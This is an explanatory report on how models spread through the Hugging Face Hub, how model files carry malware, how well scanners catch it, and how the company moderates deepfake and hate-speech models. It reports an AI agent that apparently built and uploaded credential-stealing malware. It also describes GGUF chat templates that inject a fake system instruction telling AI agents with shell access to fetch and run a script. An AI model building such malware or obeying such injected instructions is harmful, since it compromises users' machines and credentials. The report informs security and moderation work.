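# The Hugging Face Hub: open-weight distribution, moderation and malicious models

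## What is the Hugging Face Hub, and how does a model reach its users through it?

The Hugging Face Hub is the website through which most open-weight AI models reach the public. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights (the numbers it learns in training and then computes with) and run it, whether or not its code and training data are public. Hugging Face, the company behind the Hub, started in 2016 as a chatbot maker, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast*. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traces the Hub back to 2019, when it offered versions of two early language models, Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT-2.

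The Hub has grown a great deal since. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, put the Hub at more than 18 million users, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. The security researcher Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November. Huang's figures for datasets and applications are probably out of date, because Hugging Face's own autumn report, as summarised in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), lists over 1 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. The report also counts about 2 million new repositories in the first ten months of the year. In September, software that identified itself as an AI agent created roughly one in seven new repositories.

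A repository is a folder that holds one model, dataset or application together with its documentation. The Hub keeps earlier versions of the folder, so a user can get the files from a particular revision. Every model repository can include a model card, a page where the uploader describes the model, its uses and its limits. An application repository is called a Space and lets visitors try a model in the browser without installing anything.

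### From the maker to a home computer

A laboratory that wants to give away a language model opens a repository under its own name and uploads the weights, which for a large model fill many big files. It adds a small configuration file, usually config.json, with the model's type and dimensions, so that other software can rebuild the network and load the weights into it. The laboratory also writes a model card, which can contain important information that the weights don't. The Italian software firm noze, in *NVIDIA acquires Hugging Face*, points out that the card for GLM-5.3, a Chinese model from September 2026, had the recommended settings for generating text, footnotes on how its makers tested it, and instructions for running it on Ascend chips. Someone who copies only the weight files gets none of this.

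The weights come in several file formats. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and opening a pickle file can run code. Safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only the model's numbers. GGUF puts everything needed to run a language model in a single file and is popular on personal computers.

Most users download a model by writing one line of code with the repository's name, in the form "organisation/model", and a library fetches the files. noze found that the address the library contacts, huggingface.co, is a constant in its source code. A user can point the library at a mirror by changing one setting, but noze thinks nobody does this until they have to. Unless the user also names a revision, the library fetches whatever is in the main version of the repository that day.

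Other users download the model, alter it and publish the result in their own repositories. Some fine-tune it, training it further on new examples to suit a task or a style. Some merge it with a related model. Many quantize it, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model needs less memory. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, has about 27 billion parameters, judging by its name. At 16 bits (2 bytes) each, they take 54 gigabytes, which is more memory than most home computers have. At 4 bits each, they take about 13.5 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold, though the model loses some accuracy.

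Finally, someone at home downloads one of these compressed copies as a GGUF file and opens it in a program such as llama.cpp or LM Studio. Düzgün describes the file as a header and a table of metadata, followed by a list of the blocks of numbers and then the numbers themselves. The metadata include the chat template, a small script that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. Once the file is downloaded, the program can run the model without connecting to the Hub. Repositories marked as GGUF grew 464% in seven months, against 16% for those marked for transformers, Hugging Face's own Python library, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a digest of Hugging Face's August report.

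### Who makes the copies

Most conversions of a model come from people unconnected to its original developer. According to The AI Wire, Qwen itself had published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models on the Hub in August 2026, or about one in 530. This is a share of repositories, not downloads, and the official 54 may well be more popular than the average. But Longpre and colleagues found that three accounts that mainly repackage other people's models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) received over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025.

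Constellation Research quotes the August report as counting 151,448 models derived from Qwen, with 180 to 210 more added each day, and 82,506 derived from Google's models. The third-largest source was Unsloth, a community account whose builds are often based on Qwen, so many models on the Hub are derived from other derivatives. By the end of November the Qwen figure had passed 170,000, which fits the daily rate. Other totals differ because people define the family differently. In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. The practice extends beyond hobbyists. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters in the first seven months of 2026 were fine-tuned, compressed, converted or hardware-adapted versions of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese news report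 on the August figures.

A model's maker controls only its own repository. It can correct the model card, replace a faulty file, ask users to accept conditions before they download, or delete the repository, but none of this changes the copies other people have made. If the maker fixes a mistake in the chat template, everyone who converted the model has to notice and redo the conversion, and every home user has to download it again. If the maker deletes the model, the copies stay online. Hugging Face can take down any repository on its site, including copies, but it cannot remove files that users have already downloaded.

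Longpre and colleagues list the most downloaded models among repositories that first appeared between August 2024 and August 2025. A re-upload of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, is second on the list with 2.4% of downloads. Another re-upload of the same model, with "archive" in its name, has a further 1.1%. Both were downloaded more than nearly all the new models.

Uploaders to the Hub can declare which model theirs is derived from. Since May 2026, visitors have also been able to tick a "Base only" box, which, according to Hugging Face, hides every fine-tune, merge and compressed copy. But the filter relies on what uploaders declare. Longpre and colleagues had to hire annotators to establish, among other things, which models were derived from which, because the Hub's records often lacked this information.

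### How downloads are distributed

*Economies of Open Intelligence* is the most careful study of what people download. Four of its nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the team had internal logs for every week from June 2020 to August 2025, while the public can see only the last 30 days of downloads for each model. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. The remaining 851,000 of 1.88 million models had 2.2 billion downloads, 97.6% of the total. For closer study, they took the 200 most downloaded models of each week. These lists overlap heavily, so 265 weeks gave only 2,875 different models, which had 49.6% of all downloads.

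Old models keep getting downloaded by automated software that nobody has updated. For example, the automated tests for vLLM, a program for serving language models, fetch OPT-125M, a small old model that hardly anyone uses. The study's main rankings filter out such traffic by counting only downloads made within a year of a model's creation. This is reasonable for measuring what people newly adopt, but it also excludes real use of old models, which is probably substantial.

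The filtered download record falls into three periods. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40% to 60% of downloads, and the hundred biggest developers for over 90%. The typical download was a small model for classifying or searching text. Then Stable Diffusion came out, and thousands of hobbyists began publishing their own styles and variants. The share of downloads from developers outside the top twenty rose from about 20% to more than 50%. From late 2024, the combined share of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen rose quickly, reaching 14%.

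The researchers measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, so it is 1 if a single developer has the whole market and 0.01 if a hundred developers have equal shares. It fell steeply up to 2024 and began to rise again in 2025. The researchers suggest a cycle in which a new technology spreads the market among more developers and the leaders of the next wave then concentrate it again, but with only five years of data, this is a guess.

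Other shifts are steadier. The table gives some of them, weighted by downloads.

| | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models from companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 37.0% |
| Models from individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 39.6% | 38.7% |
| Quantized models | 0.0% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 12.2% |
| Models with training data disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
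| Mean size, in parameters | 215 million | 827 million | 1.76 billion | 20.8 billion |

A few users of very large models pull up the mean in the last row. The median download grew only from 326 million parameters in 2023 to 406 million in 2025.

Country shares of downloads depend more on method than other figures do. All the sources put China ahead of the United States, but they differ on the numbers. Longpre and colleagues give China 17.1% and the United States 15.8% for the year to August 2025, with most of the rest going to individual users and international groups that they could not assign to a country. Hugging Face's spring report gives China 41%. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, which covers the same study by Longpre and colleagues, gives China 44.2% and the United States 27.9%. The Decoder's figure for China represents 2.7 billion downloads, more than the paper counts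 for all countries over five years, so it almost certainly comes from the raw public counts used in the study's online dashboard rather than from the cleaned logs. Shares also depend on who is credited with a model. lmstudio-community tops the paper's ranking of recent developers with repackaged models, so the ranking evidently credits whoever published the copy, and a Qwen conversion from that account does not count as Chinese.

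Downloads in 2026 were even more concentrated than the study suggests. The AI Wire and 华尔街见闻 both report that in August, 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, while 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of the total. Among models of known size, those under 1 billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads and those above 100 billion had 1%. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and thirteen of the 25 dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 most downloaded was also among the 25 with the most "likes", the Hub's measure of popularity.

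(A much-repeated figure is probably a slip. Hugging Face's spring report says that the top 200 models take 49.6% of downloads. That is exactly the share Longpre and colleagues give for their 2,875 models. Still, usage is concentrated on any measure. Friedman, in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, took the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 and found that the top hundred had 53.4% of that group's downloads.)

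### What a download count measures

The Hub's download count measures requests for certain files. A model may consist of dozens of files, so to avoid counting one visit dozens of times, the Hub counts every request for a "query file", which is config.json by default and is set for each type of model. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* specifies that this includes HEAD requests, which ask about a file without transferring it. A program that only checks whether its copy is current can therefore add to the count. The public figures are also not deduplicated by user.

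This makes some download counts far too high and others far too low. The most downloaded model on the Hub, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, is a small tool that turns sentences into numbers for search engines, and it had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months of 2026. By comparison, Longpre and colleagues, counting one per user per day, found 2.2 billion downloads for 851,000 models in five years. A model in regular use can also show zero downloads. The answer to a thread on the company's forum, *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing zero?*, was that people were perhaps fetching the weights without requesting the query file. It also said that each GGUF file in a GGUF repository counts, so one person who tries three levels of compression may appear as three downloads. All-time totals sometimes go down, as users complain in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple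 public models*.

Companies' own download counts can differ from the Hub's. In August 2026 Alibaba announced more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months (Fortune, 2026), while Hugging Face's statistics showed 2.045 billion for the year so far, according to *Qwen обошла модели Meta и Google по загрузкам* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The gap may be because Alibaba counted downloads worldwide and Hugging Face counted only those from the Hub. By either count, Qwen was far ahead of Google (418 million) and Meta (227 million).

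Even an accurate download count would not show how many people use a model, since one copy may never be opened and another may run on a company's servers and answer a million people a day. For a harmful model, Düzgün treats the download figure as an upper limit on the number of people affected, because one person can account for several downloads. This is a sensible first estimate, but it assumes that nobody shares the file and that the Hub counts every download.

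The historical record is also incomplete. Longpre and colleagues could include only models that were still public when they collected their data, so the shares for every year leave out any model that its maker or Hugging Face had deleted by then, however many people had downloaded it.

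## How can a model file carry malware, and how much of it does the Hub catch?

A model file or repository can carry malware in anything it contains besides the weights, which are only numbers and can't harm a computer. Pickle files are dangerous because the format itself allows code to run when the file is loaded.

Pickle can save almost any Python object by storing instructions for rebuilding it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that opening a pickle file runs these instructions in order on a small interpreter built into Python. Some instructions create a simple value, such as a number or a list. Others import a Python function by name and call it with arguments from the same file. Legitimate models need to call functions this way. For example, a library may keep its weights in a special kind of object, and the file then names the library's own function for reconstructing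 that object. But pickle doesn't restrict which functions a file may name. An attacker can name one that passes a command to the operating system, and the command runs as soon as someone opens the file, with all of that person's access to the machine.

A Safetensors file contains no instructions, so it has no command for calling a function. It has a list of the blocks of numbers it contains, followed by the numbers, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün points out that the loader also refuses a file that contains anything the list doesn't account for.

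PyTorch, the main library for building models, has had a restricted loader for pickle files since 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. The loader still runs the commands in the file, but it only calls functions on a short approved list and stops if a command would call any other function.

Neither defence covers everything that people use. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of the 16,661 repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files. The risk is somewhat lower than this figure suggests, because many of these repositories also had a Safetensors copy, and users whose software picks that copy are safe. But 4,553 had only pickle files, and pickle-only repositories had more than 400 million downloads a month.

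The researchers then checked whether the restricted loader could open these models. They could analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular pickle-only repositories, and 219 (15.4%) had at least one model that the loader refuses. Many of these models simply call functions from ordinary libraries that aren't on PyTorch's list. The developers of flair, a language library, turned the restricted loader off so that their models would open. Anyone who uses such a model has to judge its safety themselves or trust a scanner.

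Kellas and colleagues' own tool, PickleBall, analyzes each library's source code to work out which functions that library's models need, and allows only those. In their test it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. That is a good result for security, but most people would probably switch off a loader that rejects one in five harmless models.

### What the scanners look for

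Hugging Face scans uploaded files and puts a warning on those that look dangerous. One of its tools, PickleScan, reads a pickle file without running it and compares the functions named in the file with a list of dangerous ones. Harmless models sometimes use functions on the list, and attackers can often find one that isn't on it because Python has many ways of doing the same thing. Kellas and colleagues built two malicious models to test this, and both got past two leading scanners.

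In February 2024, *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor*, by the software security company JFrog, put the number of malicious models on the Hub at around 100. JFrog excluded false alarms and counted only models with "real, harmful payloads". Yet one of its examples opens the calculator on a Mac, and JFrog wrote that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or bug-bounty hunters (people who earn rewards for reporting security holes) who wanted to show that their code would run.

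Another, more worrying model opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets someone else type commands on it. JFrog still suspected researchers, because the address at the other end belonged to a Korean research network and the card of a near-identical model included a warning not to download it. JFrog connected a decoy machine full of fake passwords to the attacker's server, but the connection dropped after a day, before anyone sent a command. JFrog also noted that the Hub marked such files as unsafe but still let people download them.

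In February 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more pickle models that opened reverse shells, heise online reported. The following month JFrog began scanning every model on the Hub, and its verdicts now appear among the security results for each file. JFrog claims that its scanner removes 96% of the earlier false alarms, but this figure doesn't cover malicious files that the scanner misses.

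### Attacks that don't need pickle

Safetensors protects only the weights. A repository can also include Python code for building the model, and Hugging Face's transformers library will run that code if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

JFrog's *The Agent That Robbed Itself* (24 November 2026) describes an attack of this kind, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises that report. A new account had published what looked like a small fine-tuned Llama model. The model's configuration file pointed to the attacker's code, so loading the model with the option on would run that code before the library read any weights. The code collected passwords and access keys and saved them to the attacker's repository on the Hub.

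JFrog is highly confident that an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run set off the code and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model with no weights. It contained no pickle file for a scanner to inspect, and it drew no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

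Other attackers just ask the user to run a program. In May 2026 a repository imitating OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the top of the Hub's trending list, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Its model card copied OpenAI's almost word for word but told users to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies and cryptocurrency wallets.

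The repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer, a security company, thinks both figures were almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two machine-generated patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by three digits. Nobody knows how many people ran the script. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same script in six repositories under another account, most of them named after well-known models such as Qwen and DeepSeek. Those repositories dated from 24 April, two weeks earlier.

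An attacker may not even need a lookalike name. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after a user or organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the name again. Since programs fetch models by name, old code could then download whatever the new owner uploads. (Someone who broke into Hugging Face could also tamper with models under their real names, but after an intrusion in July 2026 the company found no evidence of this, according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*.)

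GGUF files have a different weakness, the chat template. Programs such as llama.cpp run the template in a restricted engine, so it can't reach the operating system. But it can add text to the conversation that the user never sees. Düzgün found five GGUF models from two attackers that did this. The models had 2,428 downloads in total by 27 November 2026. In one attacker's models, a trigger phrase in the user's message made the template insert a fake system instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

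The other attacker, who used two "uncensored" models as bait, relied instead on users to copy and run a command, which the template instructed the model to put at the start of every answer. The malware was already on the user's disk, because the attacker had added it to the end of the GGUF file, after the last block of numbers, where llama.cpp and similar programs never read. The command extracted and started the malware, which gave the attacker remote control of a Windows machine.

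This attacker uploaded the models first and changed the templates days later, on 26 November, so checking the templates at upload would have found nothing wrong. Anyone who downloaded a copy before then probably has the malware but not the instruction to run it, so many of the 2,428 downloads may have done no harm.

### How much the scanners catch

Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, tested the scanners against their own tool, ModelShield, which works differently. It loads and runs each model in an isolated virtual machine and records the model's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer. It separates these from the requests of the surrounding software and compares them with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. Most patterns require more than one suspicious step. Reading a password file, for example, generally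 counts only if something else follows, such as sending the contents to another machine.

Ali and Case ran ModelShield on 105,000 models uploaded to the Hub between 25 March and 5 May 2026, and on 40,000 from two other model-sharing sites, Kaggle and ModelScope. They found 41 malicious models, all on the Hub, or about one in every 2,600 Hub models scanned.

Ali and Case classify only two of the 41 as real-world malware. One was disguised as a Qwen model and opened a reverse shell. A model of that kind should have had about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was 10 kilobytes. It had been online for three days and downloaded 108 times, and none of the Hub's scanners had flagged it. The other collected information about the machine and sent it out, and it had no downloads when ModelShield found it.

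Most of the rest were evidently tests. At least 31 of the 41 have "bypass" or "poc" (proof of concept) in their names, and 35 had no downloads. Security researchers look for holes in the scanners and upload their samples to the Hub, so a count of malware there includes some of their tests.

The Hub's malware scanner had flagged six of the 41, including the second piece of real malware, and some of the files in a seventh. PickleScan, which the Hub uses, caught 23 (56%) when Ali and Case ran it. They don't explain the gap, but the Hub may have had an older version, or they may have counted only the Hub's most serious warnings. Both figures probably understate how well the scanners do against ordinary malware, because so many of the 41 were attempts to get past a scanner.

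The table compares ModelShield with four static scanners, which read files without running them. The first two columns are from a test on Kellas and colleagues' collection of models.

| | Malicious files caught, of 84 | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Malicious Hub uploads caught, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
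| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the last column is automatic, because the 41 are the models it found. In the first column it has the second-worst score, and the reason is mostly a matter of definition. Of its 37 misses, 23 ran without doing anything harmful, and 16 of those only printed a message. Most of the others were broken, needed Windows or needed software that the test machine lacked. (Fickling's strange results in the first two columns are at least partly due to its inability to read PyTorch's file packaging.)

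Ali and Case ran the four static scanners on 10,000 of the models to find out what ModelShield had missed on the Hub. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 of those (about 1.4%) as malicious.

The scanners' error rate was fairly low, with 557 false alarms on 9,992 apparently harmless models, or 5.6%. But only 8 models in 10,000 were malicious, so there were about 70 false alarms for every real find. If JFrog's claimed 96% cut in false alarms applied here and lost no real finds, about 22 false alarms would remain alongside the 8 real finds, and only 27% of warnings would be correct.

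ModelShield caught 5 of the 8 models. Two of the others crashed the loading software before their code could run, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further. If ModelShield typically catches 5 in 8 malicious models, the 105,000 uploads included about 66 rather than 41. Eight cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and there may be malicious models that neither method found.

Ali and Case scanned another 224,164 models on the Hub by 19 August and found 105 more malicious ones. Again, two were real-world malware, which brings the total to four in about 329,000 models, or one in 82,000. ModelShield found one of the new pair within an hour of its upload. By then the model had been downloaded 126 times, though some of those downloads were presumably automated.

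Computing time is no great obstacle to running every new model on the Hub in this way. ModelShield takes a median of 12.3 seconds per model, compared with 0.07 seconds for PickleScan, and Ali and Case estimate that one copy can process about 4,900 models a day. The Hub has been gaining roughly 6,600 repositories a day in 2026. But the estimate leaves out download time, and ModelShield doesn't accept files above 5 gigabytes. It would also miss malware that waits before acting or works only on Windows. Ali and Case recommend using it together with static scanners.

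Düzgün's scan found 5 malicious models in 3.27 million repositories. Ali and Case's rate is about 250 times higher, but the two studies searched for different things in different places. Düzgün searched the whole Hub for GGUF files with tampered templates or hidden data. Ali and Case searched six weeks of uploads for harmful behaviour in many formats, excluding GGUF. ModelShield would have missed all five of Düzgün's models, and Düzgün's scan would almost certainly have missed all 41 of Ali and Case's. Neither figure, nor the two added together, is an estimate of how much malware the Hub holds.

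### What users do after a warning

In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. In January 2026 they took 16,977 flagged Hub models from a database run by Protect AI, another security company whose results Hugging Face shows to users. They searched public code on GitHub and found 3,757 of the models (22.1%) in 5,040 projects. The flagged models had also spread within the Hub, into 419 fine-tuned versions and 1,239 Spaces.

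Nguyen and colleagues call these models "vulnerable", meaning that they have a feature that could let harm in, such as a file format that can run code. The maker of a vulnerable model may be entirely honest, whereas a malicious model contains something that a person put there to do harm. The flagged model that appears most often in the GitHub code is a tiny test model from Hugging Face itself. The one with the most fine-tuned versions is YOLO11, an image-recognition model from Ultralytics, which maintains a popular library for such models. If Protect AI's alarms are right about as often as those in Ali and Case's test, the great majority of the 16,977 are harmless.

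Some developers may have written their code before the warning appeared, and others may have looked at the warning and correctly dismissed it, so the 22.1% doesn't mean that thousands are knowingly running malware.

However, the code gives little sign that developers checked the flagged models. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 of the projects for recurring patterns in how developers load these models. None of the patterns included code to verify where a model came from or clean the file before loading it. Some developers had switched on trust_remote_code for a flagged model.

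## What does Hugging Face remove, restrict or leave online?

A malware warning leaves the decision to the user, but Hugging Face can also restrict or remove a repository. The company's content policy bans hate speech, harassment, sexual content made without explicit consent and all sexual content involving minors, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The policy also bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*.

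Most of these bans concern what an upload contains rather than what someone could make with it. One clause does require uploaders to reduce the risk that others use their files to generate child abuse material or terrorist propaganda, though ConductAtlas lists it as a rule for Australian users. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, the company can also act against content outside the listed categories if new developments in AI create new risks.

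Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* (2023) lists the measures the company considers when users flag a model as high-risk. The table shows these measures, along with a tag for violent or sexual content that anyone can propose adding to a model card.

| Measure | What changes | Who can still download the files |
|---|---|---|
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | Visitors click through a warning | Anyone |
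| Lower visibility | The model drops down the trending list and feeds | Anyone |
| Gating | Visitors must accept conditions or get approval | Accepted users |
| Making the repository private | The page disappears from public view | The owner and the owner's collaborators |
| Disabling | A notice replaces the files | Nobody |

The tag and lower visibility don't stop anyone who knows a model's name from downloading it, because programs fetch models by name without displaying the warning or using the trending list. The company can also suspend or close the uploader's account.

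### How gating works

The owner of a repository turns on gating in its settings and writes the conditions for access. Visitors can still read the model card, but to get the files they must log in, accept the conditions and share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can let the Hub accept everyone who agrees, or can approve each request by hand. An accepted user then creates an access token, a long password for programs, and gives it to the library that downloads the model. When the library requests a file, the Hub checks whether the token's account has access.

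The owner of a gated repository can withdraw someone's access later, but this only prevents new downloads, since a saved copy runs without contacting the Hub. Anyone with a copy can upload it to a new repository, which has no gate unless that person adds one. With automatic approval, gating mostly gives the owner a list of people who agreed to the terms.

### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face rushed to release gating in June 2022 because of one model, GPT-4chan. Yannic Kilcher, a machine-learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, had made it by fine-tuning an open-weight language model on posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, where racism and antisemitism are common. The Gradient (2022) reports that bots running the model posed as people and wrote over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days. Kilcher published a video about this on 3 June and put the model on the Hub with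 a browser demo.

Part of the argument over GPT-4chan took place on the model's page, in KCramer's discussion thread *Decision to Post*. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, wanted the model restricted to researchers who register and describe their project, as is common with medical data. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that it could do and older free models couldn't.

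Three days after the upload, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, joined the thread. Delangue called the 4chan experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but wrote that the company would keep the model, on condition that the model card and video warned about its problems and that the demo was off. Delangue argued that researchers could learn what a model trained on such data does, and could use it to study a part of the web that already ends up in the training data of other models. GPT-4chan had also beaten GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, which Delangue took as a sign of the test's limitations. (Kilcher had advertised the model as the more truthful of the two. The Gradient points out that both did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so the lead means little.)

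Other users objected that turning off the demo addressed the smaller risk. A visitor to the demo gets one text at a time, but someone with the weights can generate thousands and post them automatically, as Kilcher had just done. The users asked Hugging Face to take the model down until gating was ready. The company released gating early and applied it to GPT-4chan, then soon blocked access altogether. By then the model had over 1,400 downloads, and several people had put copies on other sites.

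The critics were right that Hugging Face could have turned off the demo at any time, but it had no way to take back the weights. Kilcher had contacted the company before the release, and one of its employees later wrote that the company should probably have asked him to delay it.

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, note that Hugging Face had no content policy for Delangue to apply in such a case, and no moderation department like those at social networks. A year after the case, Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presented an updated policy with consent as its "core value", covering both what users see and how others represent them.

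### Why models are hard to moderate

Gorwa and Veale argue that a model is both content and a tool. It is content because it can memorise and reproduce texts or images from its training data, so the model file may in effect contain copyrighted or illegal material. It is a tool because people can use it in many ways that its maker didn't choose. For example, researchers could use GPT-4chan to train a hate speech filter, but a harasser could use it to write hate speech.

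Models are harder to moderate than pictures on a social network, because a moderator can judge a picture by looking at it but has to guess what thousands of people will do with a model. One harmful model can also produce far more harmful material than a single post contains. Banning models built for harm isn't enough, because people can adapt general-purpose models for the same purposes.

Hugging Face's rules leave room for judgement. The company took down several models that generated recordings of the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*, a co-founder said in one case that making models for "political purposes" broke the terms of the underlying software, and that Hugging Face's own terms forbade impersonation without consent. But 404 Media found models on the Hub that did essentially the same thing with President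 Joe Biden's voice.

The public evidence doesn't show why Hugging Face removed the Xi models but not the Biden ones. Treating the models as content doesn't explain the difference, since both sets imitate a politician's voice. Nor does treating them as tools, since both could be used for satire or deception. The rule on consent applies equally to Xi and Biden, and the rule on political purposes could explain the difference only if the Biden models used software with different terms. Political pressure is one possible explanation, because the removals came to light weeks after Hugging Face confirmed that China had blocked its site. Another is that somebody reported the Xi models and nobody reported the others.

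### Sexual deepfakes

The policy is much clearer about sexual images of real people, but enforcement has been inconsistent. Many of the tools for making these images are LoRAs, small files that adjust an image generator to produce, for example, a particular person's face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 model variants for making deepfakes on Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site.

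In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned models of real people and deleted at least 50,000. Its users organised to save them, and by July over 5,000 were on the Hub, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Most depicted female celebrities. The uploaders gave them generic names such as "Test model", so a moderator couldn't tell from the page whom a model depicted.

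404 Media noted that Hugging Face's policy does not explicitly forbid models of a real person's likeness. The policy bans sexual content made without consent, but a likeness model produces that only if someone prompts it to. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, which people might use for mockery.

This defence doesn't work for the files that Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* described the same month. Their names or descriptions showed they were for use with pornographic image generators. One, which had been online for almost five months, was for sexual images of an actress who looked like a teenager. When asked about this, Hugging Face's spokesperson invited people to report such content. After Transformer sent links to everything in the article, the company removed some of the models but left others up, including a video model that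 referred to the actress at 15. It did not ban the main uploaders.

Eleven months later, in June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. By then, Hugging Face had removed the model of the teenage-looking actress and some of the other files, but most of the uploaders from the first investigation still seemed to have accounts.

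Unlike Spaces, LoRAs take some skill to use, because the user has to download them and combine them with an image generator. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, studied Spaces in three ways.

They first collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that output images or video. Of these nearly 500 Spaces, only 3%, or about 15, showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the user's request or photo. This method could miss a safeguard outside the Space's own code, for example if the Space sends requests to another company's model and that company filters them.

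They then tested the models behind the nine top-ranked image-editing Spaces, using an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain request to make her topless. Seven produced the requested image. The sample was small and not random, and even in a random sample, seven out of nine would be compatible with a true rate between about 45% and 94%. The result still shows that a person with no technical skill could easily find a working tool near the top of the search results.

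Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests. A language model classified 73% as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the photo, and 95% of those people were women. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) concerned a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognisable public figure, and the researchers couldn't tell how many of the other photos showed real people.

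The 73% isn't necessarily a lower bound, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they didn't advertise their Spaces as sexual. Mainstream image tools block sexual requests, so people who want fake nudes have more reason than others to try an unknown Space. Every attempt also failed, so some users probably reworded their requests and tried again, and each retry would count as a new request. The share across all image-editing Spaces could well be lower, though it would have to be far lower to be reassuring.

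### The company's response

Hugging Face did not at first answer WIRED's questions about the findings. Some pages promoting "nudifying" services disappeared after WIRED got in touch, but WIRED couldn't establish whether that was the reason. On 30 July 2026 Senator Margaret Wood Hassan, the senior Democrat on the Joint Economic Committee, wrote to Delangue (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Citing WIRED's article, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and was working on it, but considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. Hassan asked for answers by 20 August on whether the company had tried to do so, how many "nudifying" tools it had found and removed, and how a victim could report one.

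Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could "easily" filter what goes into and comes out of a Space. The company's objection has some merit, because each Space is a program written by its own author and a single filter would have to work with all of them. But dangerous Spaces can be found in other ways. On 5 August, an update to AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. The group had already run it on the Hub.

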